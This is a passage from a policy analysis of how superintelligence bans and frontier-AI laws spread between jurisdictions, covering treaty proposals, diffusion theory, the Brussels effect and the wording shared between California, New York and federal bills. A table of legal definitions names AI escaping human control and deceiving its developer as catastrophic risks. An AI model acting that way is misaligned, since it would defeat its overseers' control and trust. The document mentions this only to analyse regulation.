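Legislators can also pass the domestic rules that a treaty would require before any country signs it. They could use a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered sites that inspectors could watch.

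The cluster limit is so low because of how long a small cluster would take to break the training limit. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

That is about five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster just below the limit could break the treaty, but only very slowly, unless they combined several such clusters.

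Parliament could enact a register of chips, inspection powers and a criminal offence now, and let ministers fill in the numbers when a treaty was ready. The British draft already contains supplier registers and inspections, although they are much less thorough. The US House bill's reported threshold of 10^25 is ten times too high for this treaty.

Britain did something similar for nuclear tests. The Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 made it a crime to cause a nuclear explosion and provided for international inspectors. Parliament let ministers choose when to bring the Act into force, so they could wait for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Britain ratified the treaty that year, but the treaty still has no legal force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Passing the Act made it easier for Britain to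 join but did not persuade those countries to ratify.

Preparing a law early also reveals legal problems while negotiators can still deal with them. The institute's draft would restrict research into better AI methods, and an American facing prison for publishing such research would argue that the law violated freedom of speech. Copying treaty language into criminal law can also cause trouble. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it copied the treaty's very broad definition of a chemical weapon. Prosecutors then charged a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014) because it did not believe Congress had meant to cover such a local crime.

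### Why a statute might make a promise more credible

A government's promise to stop work on superintelligence is worth little if its legislature may reject the treaty or its successor may abandon it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and must also win approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would win that approval a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

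Suppose Washington wants a long pause and Beijing a short one. If Congress would approve any pause of two years or more, and the Chinese leadership would accept up to six, negotiators can agree on anything from two to six years. If Congress then passes a law that lifts export controls only for countries with a pause of at least five years, the range shrinks to between five and six, and American negotiators can honestly tell the Chinese that they cannot offer chips for a shorter pause. But if the law required seven years, there would be no deal, because the Chinese leadership would not accept more than six.

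Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks its word deliberately and one that cannot get its promise approved at home. The Clinton administration's promise on climate change was of the second kind. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries. The administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, but never sent it to the Senate. A ban that had already passed Congress would partly reassure other governments that a promise could win approval at home, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all vote, and Democrats will have 56.

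James Fearon, another political scientist, argued in 1997 that leaders can make their intentions believable by sinking costs or by tying their hands. Sinking costs means taking an immediate loss that they cannot recover, as when a government spends money to move troops. Tying their hands means arranging to suffer a loss later if they break their word. A ban can do both. The British draft would sink costs because investors would lose money as soon as companies closed their projects, and courts would have to destroy hardware, though only after a conviction. It would tie ministers' hands only loosely, since any later majority in the Commons could repeal it.

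An American ban would be harder to repeal, but the president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. A trigger clause sinks almost no costs until it takes effect, so a foreign government might not take it seriously. In Fearon's model, leaders usually do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs. But he was studying threats during international crises, where everyone can see whether a leader backs down. A laboratory could secretly break a promise not to build superintelligence, so inspections matter at least as much as the form of the law.

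### American and Chinese diplomacy as it stands

Trump's administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern the technology centrally. In his own UN speech a year later, Trump described superintelligence as a race. He repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" in November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.)

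He has been more willing to talk to China alone. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Here too, "super intelligence" probably means AI in general.

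On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful to a future treaty, since inspectors from both sides would need to agree on what a dangerous test result looks like.

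Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. The next day Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ.

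Bessent also announced the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement after the talks. The governments have not defined what counts as a major military action or explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

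Congress could strengthen the American half of that promise by writing it into the annual defence bill and defining which decisions need a person's approval. China would then have a text to examine and perhaps match. But only Trump can negotiate the guardrails, and he and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the new Congress takes office.

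## Why do laws spread from one country to another?

Laws often spread without a treaty. A legislature may copy a foreign law because it seems to work, because a rival's law is drawing investment away, because a powerful country demands it, or because countries it admires have similar laws. Companies can also spread a law by following it outside the country that passed it. A rule on what companies may sell can spread this way, but a ban on building superintelligence would spread mainly if governments chose to copy it. The governments with the most AI developers to lose would have the strongest reasons to wait for each other to pass one first.

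### Four reasons to copy a foreign law

*Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) opens a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy. It describes four ways policies spread between countries: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, while many governments sold state companies and let in foreign capital. Each change began in a few countries, sped up and then levelled off. Governments copying each other would produce this pattern, but it might also appear if none of them looked abroad. Simmons and colleagues therefore start by assuming that every government decided independently, then look for evidence that domestic causes cannot explain the timing.

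Learning means that a government changes its beliefs after seeing what happened elsewhere. If learning is at work, adoptions should follow good results abroad and become more common as the evidence gets stronger. This is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a successful ban would look like nothing happening. Suppose an observer thinks a ban is equally likely to work or to make no difference. If it works, a year without superintelligence is certain, and if it makes no difference, such a year still has a 95% chance. After one such year, the observer's confidence that the ban works should be:

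0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

Governments could learn much faster what a country loses by passing a ban. If Britain passed one and Google DeepMind's researchers stayed in London, other countries would have good evidence that they could do the same without losing much. But governments do not always weigh evidence fairly. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of rich countries that were cutting public employment. These countries acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. A government convinced that it is in a race might treat evidence about superintelligence the same way.

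Competition means that a government reacts to a foreign law because the law affects its own country's investment or exports. When competition is the cause, countries follow their direct commercial rivals, whether or not those rivals are powerful or successful. Strict rules can last while similar countries all have them, because companies have nowhere better to go. If one country relaxes its rules, its rivals may follow for fear of losing jobs. They may do so even if the looser rules bring no real advantage, as long as investors believe they do.

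Coercion means that a powerful country or institution changes a weaker country's incentives. To prove it, researchers have to show who applied the pressure, that they wanted the policy, and that the countries adopting it depended on them. The export condition in S. 4214 would be an example. If it worked, countries that rely on American chips should pass comparable laws before countries that don't. Even then, the pressure might not be the cause. Some governments accept conditions on international loans because they already want the reforms and would like someone else to blame, and a minister who favoured a ban could use American pressure the same way.

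Emulation means copying a law because of who has it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, compare it to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. Avoiding a hot stove after seeing someone get burned would be learning instead. The sign of emulation is that governments copy leading countries, or countries that share their language, religion or history, before anyone knows the results. They may also adopt laws they cannot carry out. For example, many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries.

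A country with no frontier developers would give up almost nothing by banning superintelligence, and might do so to show that it is responsible. Twenty such bans would look like rapid diffusion but would not stop any projects. They might still help make a ban respectable in countries that do have developers.

### How researchers test for diffusion

Researchers usually test these explanations with an event-history model. For each government and each year, they record whether it adopted the law, and they stop counting that government once it has. A common version, called a logit model, has this form:

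ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × D + c × A

Here p is the chance that a government without the law adopts it that year, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. D stands for domestic conditions, such as income or the party in power, and A measures earlier adoption elsewhere. Researchers estimate a, b and c from the data. If c is clearly above zero, then among governments in similar domestic conditions, those with more earlier adoption elsewhere are more likely to adopt the law. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers use several versions of A, such as the share of trade rivals that have the law.

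Shipan and Volden applied this method to smoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. The table shows their estimates, converted into changes in the odds that a city adopted such a law in a given year. The last column uses conditions from two years earlier instead of current ones.

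| Mechanism | Condition | Change in odds | Change in odds, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Cities with another 10% of the state's population have the law | +38% | +28% |
| Emulation | The nearest larger city has the law | +58% | +28% |
| Competition | Nearby cities without the law have ten times the city's population | −27% | −22% |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | −29% | −34% |
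| Coercion | The state has also preempted local laws | A further −94% | A further −94% |

A city with a 2% chance of adopting a law in a given year has odds of about 0.0204. If cities with 30% of the state's population then adopt the law, the estimated effect of learning multiplies those odds by e^0.96, or 2.6, raising the chance to about 5%. Over ten years at that rate, the city's chance of adopting the law would be about 40% instead of 18%. If the state preempted local laws, the 2% annual chance would fall to roughly 0.1%.

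The effect of a larger neighbour faded fastest, as the theory predicts if cities were copying a leader without waiting for results. Larger cities relied less on imitation and learned more from others, perhaps because they had more professional staff.

The study also shows why researchers should test the mechanisms together. When Shipan and Volden tested emulation alone, a city seemed three times as likely to pass a law if its larger neighbour had one. Most of that effect disappeared once they included the other mechanisms. Even their estimate for learning is indirect, because it measures a city's opportunity to learn, not whether officials studied the results.

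These percentages can't be assumed to hold for countries, which differ much more than American cities do, but similar tests can separate the mechanisms for countries too. Simmons and colleagues report that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors after their main competitors had signed them. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. A shared region, language or colonial history made no detectable difference, so there was little sign of emulation.

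### Galton's problem and the bills of 2026

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many had developed their customs independently and how many had borrowed them. Researchers who study how laws spread face the reverse of Galton's problem, because countries that appear to copy each other may be responding separately to the same event.

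Shipan and Volden dealt with this partly by giving each year its own term in the model. If a medical report in one year made every city more willing to restrict smoking, that term would absorb the effect. Only differences between cities in the same year would count as evidence of diffusion. They also controlled for local conditions, such as education and income, because neighbouring cities are often alike.

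The British and American superintelligence bills both followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026, so it is hard to tell whether one influenced the other. If several countries passed bans in 2027, a researcher would have to check whether countries with close ties to an early adopter acted sooner than others that were equally worried about the incidents. Matching texts would be useful evidence but not proof, because two parliaments could receive the same wording from ControlAI without either reacting to the other.

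There are no adoptions of superintelligence laws to analyse yet. Even five or six would be too few to separate the effects of four mechanisms from those of domestic politics. Shipan and Volden had more than 32,000 observations, each covering one city, one year and one type of law. The first evidence on superintelligence laws will probably have to come from debates, drafts and interviews with the people who wrote the drafts.

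### How companies spread a law through markets

A law can affect people abroad before any other legislature copies it. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described the California effect. Companies must meet California's strict environmental standards to sell in its large market, and they often find it cheaper to make all their products that way. Bradford (2012) extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect*. A de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules worldwide without any legal duty to do so. Those companies may then ask their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. If a government agrees, the result is a de jure Brussels effect.

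*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for a country's rules to spread worldwide through markets. A law on superintelligence would meet some of them much better than others.

**Market size.** Foreign companies adapt to a law when the market it covers is worth more to them than the cost of complying. EU rules on recycling old cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. Most AI companies would be reluctant to leave the American or EU market. Britain has only about 3% of the world economy, so it would be easier to give up. A company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions might give up any of these markets.

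A government needs regulatory capacity, meaning enough expertise to write workable rules and enough power to keep out companies that break them. Britain has some of this expertise in AISI, whose American counterpart has a much smaller budget. Neither institute has had to decide whether a foreign company's model is a superintelligence. Companies would have little reason to obey a rule if officials could not tell who was breaking it.

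If a company applies one standard everywhere, it has to choose the strictest, so a law has to be strict to spread this way. A ban easily meets this condition. Together, different bans could be stricter than any one country intended. A company that wanted one model for the American and British markets would have to make sure it met neither bill's definition of superintelligence.

A country's laws are more likely to spread if the people or businesses they regulate cannot easily move abroad. The EU mostly regulates goods sold to European consumers, who are unlikely to leave the EU to buy a different product. Investors, however, can move their money, and shipowners can register their ships under another country's flag. A ban on developing superintelligent AI would regulate laboratories, some of which could relocate, so Britain would meet this condition less well than the United States.

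A law can spread when companies will not make separate versions of a product for different countries. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and it can have economic, technical or legal causes. Dow Chemical applied the EU's chemical rules to all its production. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, the deal ended worldwide, although American officials had approved it. Working hours, by contrast, are easy to vary from country to country.

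Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn this last condition into a comparison of profits. Leaving out smaller costs, a company will sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere if:

foreign revenue from the compliant version > foreign revenue from a separate version − cost of making that version

Suppose an AI company would earn $10 billion outside the EU from an unrestricted model and $9.7 billion from a compliant one. If the EU rule affected the early stages of training, building a separate unrestricted model might cost $1 billion, leaving $9 billion, so the company would sell the compliant model everywhere. If the rule only required a label on the screen, a separate version might cost $10 million. The company would then keep $9.99 billion by showing the label only in the EU.

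A ban on superintelligence fails this test because no version of the banned product would comply. A company could sell its model where it was legal and block customers in the country with the ban, without having to train a second model.

### Rules on selling and rules on building

A country's product rules affect foreign companies because those companies must follow the rules to sell there. Rules on what companies may build apply to work inside laboratories, and a foreign laboratory can ignore them unless the country makes access to its market depend on how companies developed their products.

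Governments have sometimes barred imports because of what the producer did abroad. The American shrimp ban depended on how foreign boats caught the shrimp. Since 2013 the EU has barred new cosmetics whose manufacturers relied on new animal tests to prove them safe, wherever they did the tests. In AI, a country could refuse to admit any product from a company that was building superintelligence anywhere in the world. If the company had $40 billion in annual revenue and earned a quarter of it in that country, it would lose $10 billion in revenue a year by continuing. The charter that the American bill would require could include such a condition.

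The condition would affect a company like Google, which sells ordinary AI products almost everywhere, but not a military laboratory or a start-up without customers. Officials would also need evidence of what a company was doing abroad, and the company's home government might forbid it to let foreign inspectors in.

The EU's climate rules for airlines show how foreign governments can resist. The EU required airlines to hold permits for all the emissions of any flight that took off or landed in Europe. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, according to American testimony that Bradford cites. Many governments objected, including those of the United States and China. In late 2012 the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights, and Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. The EU backed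 down even though it had a large market and a strict rule that airlines could not easily avoid. A country that used market access to stop American or Chinese AI research should expect at least as much opposition.

### A forecast for European AI rules

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They based it on the Commission's April 2021 proposal and expected some of its rules to spread through both companies and foreign legislation.

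They thought companies were most likely to apply the EU's rules abroad for "high-risk" systems, which they estimated made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices were a strong candidate, and software for managing workers a plausible one. Duties to manage risks, keep records and make systems secure seemed easier to export than rules for government uses of AI, which vary by country. The Commission estimated that the proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. For many products, that could cost less than maintaining two versions.

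The proposal had no special rules for large general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, but they noted that legislators might add some. They expected a de facto effect for some of these models, especially if compliance required "early forking", which means changing the basic system near the start of development. A rule on training data, unlike a warning label, would have this effect.

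They did not expect the Act's bans to spread through markets, because a ban removes a product from the EU without giving companies a compliant version to sell elsewhere. At most, a ban might make the product less acceptable abroad. This is the prediction most relevant to superintelligence, and it suggests that a rule requiring particular tests or safeguards would spread through companies more easily than a ban.

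For foreign legislation, Siegmann and Anderljung identified four channels:

- Other countries could use the EU law as a blueprint.
- The EU could promote its rules in international bodies.
- Companies that already complied could lobby their own governments for similar rules.
- The EU could make trade or other benefits conditional on similar rules, although they thought this implausible for the AI Act.

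They found it especially plausible that smaller countries would follow the blueprint if they trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to oppose it. They thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, but expected it to exempt its own government's uses of AI. American states, notably California, might copy parts of the Act even if Congress did not.

Lobbying by companies is the weakest part of the theory. Siegmann and Anderljung found that it had helped to spread American and Californian rules, but they knew of only one EU example, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. Lobbying would do even less to spread a ban on superintelligence. A company that obeys a costly safety rule may want its competitors to face the same cost, but a foreign company that could still build superintelligence at home would have no such reason to ask for a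 ban.

### When to expect imitation, indifference or a contest for developers

A country is most likely to copy a ban when it would lose little by doing so and trusts the government that passed the ban first. New Zealand has close ties to Britain and no frontier AI developer, so it could easily copy a British ban. A country with a large economy would probably want more evidence, for example that the first country had enforced its law without losing most of its AI industry.

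A government is likely to be indifferent to another country's law if it has few ties to that country, faces no pressure from it and sees no danger to itself. Companies may also be indifferent if they can block customers in that country and keep operating elsewhere. A British ban with no condition on market access could therefore leave most foreign governments and laboratories unaffected.

Countries are likely to compete for developers when they want the same companies and can quickly offer them chips, electricity and visas. If Britain banned superintelligence, France might gain researchers by refusing to do the same. Governments that privately favoured a ban could then delay it, as cities delayed banning smoking in restaurants while their neighbours still allowed it.

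The pressure on those cities eased as more neighbours passed laws, because customers had fewer places to go. The pressure on countries that ban superintelligence might not ease so gradually, because one country with enough chips and electricity could take in developers from everywhere else, and it would gain more as other countries joined the ban. Bans in the United States and China would remove most of the pressure, but bans in thirty countries without that capacity would barely reduce it.

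## Have AI laws spread between jurisdictions so far?

AI laws have spread, but countries have mostly borrowed ideas from each other rather than wording. Several countries have adopted the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk, usually without its large fines. Within the United States, legislators have copied whole definitions from one state to another and into federal bills. The British and American bills on superintelligence share a cause and some concepts but hardly any wording.

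Shared wording is good evidence that one legislature copied another, especially if the phrase is odd or contains a mistake. A shared concept is weaker evidence, because legislators in different countries often listen to the same experts and sometimes respond independently to the same problem. Of the 14 parliaments from Algeria to Cyprus listed by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, half have passed, introduced or considered legal measures against deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) since the start of 2025. Deepfake tools reached all these countries at about the same time, so many would probably have acted without watching the others.

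### What other countries took from the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring and medicine, and requires labels on some AI-generated content. The Inter-Parliamentary Union sees the Act's influence in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, and describes Brazil's main AI bill as inspired by it.

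Legislators in six of the eleven non-EU parliaments that the survey lists from Algeria to Cyprus have proposed special rules for high-risk or "high-impact" AI. The six are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, and the survey attributes only Brazil's proposed rules to EU influence. The concept is clearly popular, but it is hard to tell how many of the six took it from the EU.

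| Country | What resembles the EU Act | What the country left out or changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for AI in sensitive fields, labels on AI-generated content, a local representative for large foreign companies | No list of banned practices, and a top fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines |
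| Brazil | Banned uses, high-risk uses and a supervising authority | Adds payment to copyright holders whose work trains AI | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, with no vote in the Chamber of Deputies recorded by May 2026 |
| Vietnam | Risk classes, and checks on high-risk systems | Adds state support for Vietnamese AI companies | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Risk classes, and bans on manipulative AI and social scoring | Much shorter, without the EU's special regime for the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
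| Japan | Very little | No penalties for companies | In force since 2025 |
| Britain | Very little | Relies on existing regulators | No general AI statute |
| Canada | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Left much of the detail to later regulations | Lapsed in January 2025 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the best-known case of possible EU influence, because parliament passed it less than five months after the EU Act entered into force. But Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the European Commission published its proposal. The final law also borrows from more than one place, since its safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 training operations, which is the American threshold and ten times the EU's. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €35 million is about 2,000 times the top Korean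 fine.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe the Korean approach as combining development policy with a comprehensive AI statute. Korea has several companies that build their own large models, such as Naver and LG, and it left out the parts of the EU Act that would have threatened them most. Kazakhstan has no comparable developers and copied some of the EU's bans. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if governments borrow foreign rules more readily when their own companies have little to lose.

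Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, when legislators could already study the European and Korean laws, but chose a much lighter approach. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Officials can publicly name a company that behaves badly but cannot fine it. Japan adopted a national AI law at about the same time as its neighbours but did not adopt the EU's rules, so a study that only counted countries with an AI law would still count Japan as a case of successful diffusion.

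Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act came closer to the European model. The government introduced it in June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission proposed the EU's law and two years before the EU finished it, so Canada could have borrowed only from a draft. The bill also contained criminal provisions on reckless uses of AI. It lapsed when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, and the government has not revived it.

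Too few countries outside the EU have general AI laws for a statistical test to separate the possible reasons for adopting them. Copying is also hard to detect by comparing texts, because most software for finding copied passages works within one language. It would miss an EU article that a Korean official had translated sentence by sentence.

### From California's veto to a federal bill

The American evidence is much better because the texts are in one language and often describe the same companies. California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

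Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed Wiener's SB 53. This law kept the compute threshold Newsom had criticised but replaced most of SB 1047's duties with requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents.

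The threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same phrase. The threshold later appeared in two federal texts by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act that partly replaced it. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order.

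The federal texts also share most of California's other definitions.

| Term | SB 53 (California, 2025) | Federal draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | The same, with more than $50 million in annual revenue | As in California, if it operates in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Catastrophic risk: scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The same figures, without "single incident" | As in California |
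| Catastrophic risk: causes | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control | The same, but the help with weapons must not be publicly available | As in June, with cyber weapons added |
| Catastrophic risk: exceptions | Public information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Lawful federal activity | As in California |
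| Critical safety incident | Tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Tampering, loss of control, or failure of safety measures, with no injury required | As in California, but tampering and loss of control count without injury |

Some of the shared wording is too unusual to be a coincidence. Under SB 53 and both federal texts, a model can pose a catastrophic risk by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and all three specify that theft includes theft "by false pretense". Drafters working independently might all include theft, but they would be unlikely to all add that phrase.

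The FRONTIER Act, the second federal text, is closer to California's SB 53 than the first, the June draft. SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident can be divided into 14 elements, such as the 50-person threshold, the single-incident requirement and each exception. Eight appear in the June draft in some form, and all 14 in the FRONTIER Act as published by the U.S. House. The sponsors may have wanted to spare companies from following two slightly different definitions, but they did not copy California's injury requirement.

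The FRONTIER Act also contains a drafting mistake of the kind that copying often produces. It requires a frontier developer's computing power to meet the specifications in "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The twelfth definition is "frontier model" and l is the twelfth letter, so someone apparently changed the letters to numbers without correcting the references. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer contains a very similar reference with the correct letter.

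New York's legislature wrote its own definitions into the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of this language with California's, including its casualty threshold of 50. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. New York kept its own deadline for reporting incidents, however, so companies still have to meet two deadlines.

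Advocacy groups helped spread the text between states. Encode, a youth-founded AI campaign group, co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills and supported the RAISE Act. The companies also wanted common rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. This resembles the lobbying that Bradford's theory predicts, except that OpenAI wanted an exemption from a second set of rules rather than stricter rules for its competitors. SB 53 did not accept the EU code as a substitute.

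The duty to publish a safety plan is central to both SB 53 and the EU code, and it probably comes from the same source in each. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such plans. In 2025, California made a version of that promise law, and the EU put one into official guidance. The EU code came out two months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the dates alone don't show that California copied it.

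### How parts of the vetoed bill returned

Legislators have since revived several parts of SB 1047 separately. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which Newsom had rejected along with the rest of SB 1047. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in its commentary *A view from DC* that the June federal draft expanded that idea and that the draft's scope was very similar to that of all three state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have done. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official suspend a dangerous model.

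A failed bill can therefore influence other legislatures. SB 1047 gave them a text to debate, and the veto showed which parts a sympathetic governor would not accept. Supporters of the superintelligence bills can reasonably hope for similar influence, even if their bills fail. However, the first parts of SB 1047 to spread were its definitions and reporting requirements, and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models has not become law anywhere in the United States.

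If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it will restrict the state lawmaking that led to it. Illinois, for example, was able to add audits to California's model only because no federal law stopped it. The sponsors want one national standard to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill would preempt new state laws, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, whereas the June draft, in DLA Piper's reading, could also have displaced the three existing state laws on frontier developers.

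The copied threshold would also be hard to correct. The U.S. House bill would let officials raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it. If researchers learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and states might no longer be free to act first.

### Whether the EU's delay spread

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 later postponed several of them, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

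If other governments had weakened their laws because the EU did, their decisions should have come after the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. The main ones came earlier:

- Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.
- Colorado postponed its AI Act, which used European terms such as "high-risk" and "deployer", in August 2025.
- South Korea's science ministry had already announced its grace period on fines when the Commission made its proposal.

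Vietnam passed its law three weeks after the EU proposed delaying its own, so the proposal evidently did not discourage it. The timing doesn't settle whether the EU influenced other governments, because they could have seen the delay coming. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A Korean official who read about that request might have felt safer giving Korean companies more time. But Korea and Colorado also faced complaints from their own companies, which explain their delays without any influence from the EU. When Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were a more immediate threat than anything the EU had done.

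The evidence of American influence is somewhat better. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that British ministers had delayed their promised AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. British ministers gave their own reasons for not signing, so the two refusals alone do not prove that the United States pressured Britain.

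American influence more plausibly explains why Canada did not revive its bill than why the bill failed. The bill failed when Parliament's session ended, two weeks before Trump took office, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. But CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that several countries, including Canada, turned towards the economic benefits of AI as the new US administration took office.

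The mood in Canada has since changed again. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing", though he would not say directly whether he thought AI posed an existential risk. He pointed to $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI. None of these measures is a law on frontier models. Warnings from people inside American AI companies had reopened the debate that month, so Canadian politicians may respond to events in the United States even when the American president opposes regulation.

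### Whether the British and American bans share a text

The British and American superintelligence bills appeared too close together for either's sponsors to have copied the other's public text. On 3 September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the American ban "forthcoming legislation". Sobel introduced the British bill five days later, and ControlAI's 42-clause draft must have taken much longer than that to write. The drafters could have exchanged ideas privately, since ControlAI also lobbies members of Congress, but there is no public evidence that they shared a draft.

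Different people seem to have written the two definitions. ControlAI's is about power over the state, while the American one, as Common Dreams quotes it, begins with human cognition. Both would cover a system that could overthrow the government, but they share no distinctive phrase.

The American definition is much closer to one in another bill in Congress. The definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill of September 2025 refers to "human cognitive performance and capabilities" across "most domains", and covers AI that someone could easily modify to qualify. Sanders and Casar's first summary used the wording on human performance and easy modification, and their later version used "most domains". The left-wing sponsors of a ban thus seem to have taken much of their definition from a bill led by Hawley, a conservative Republican.

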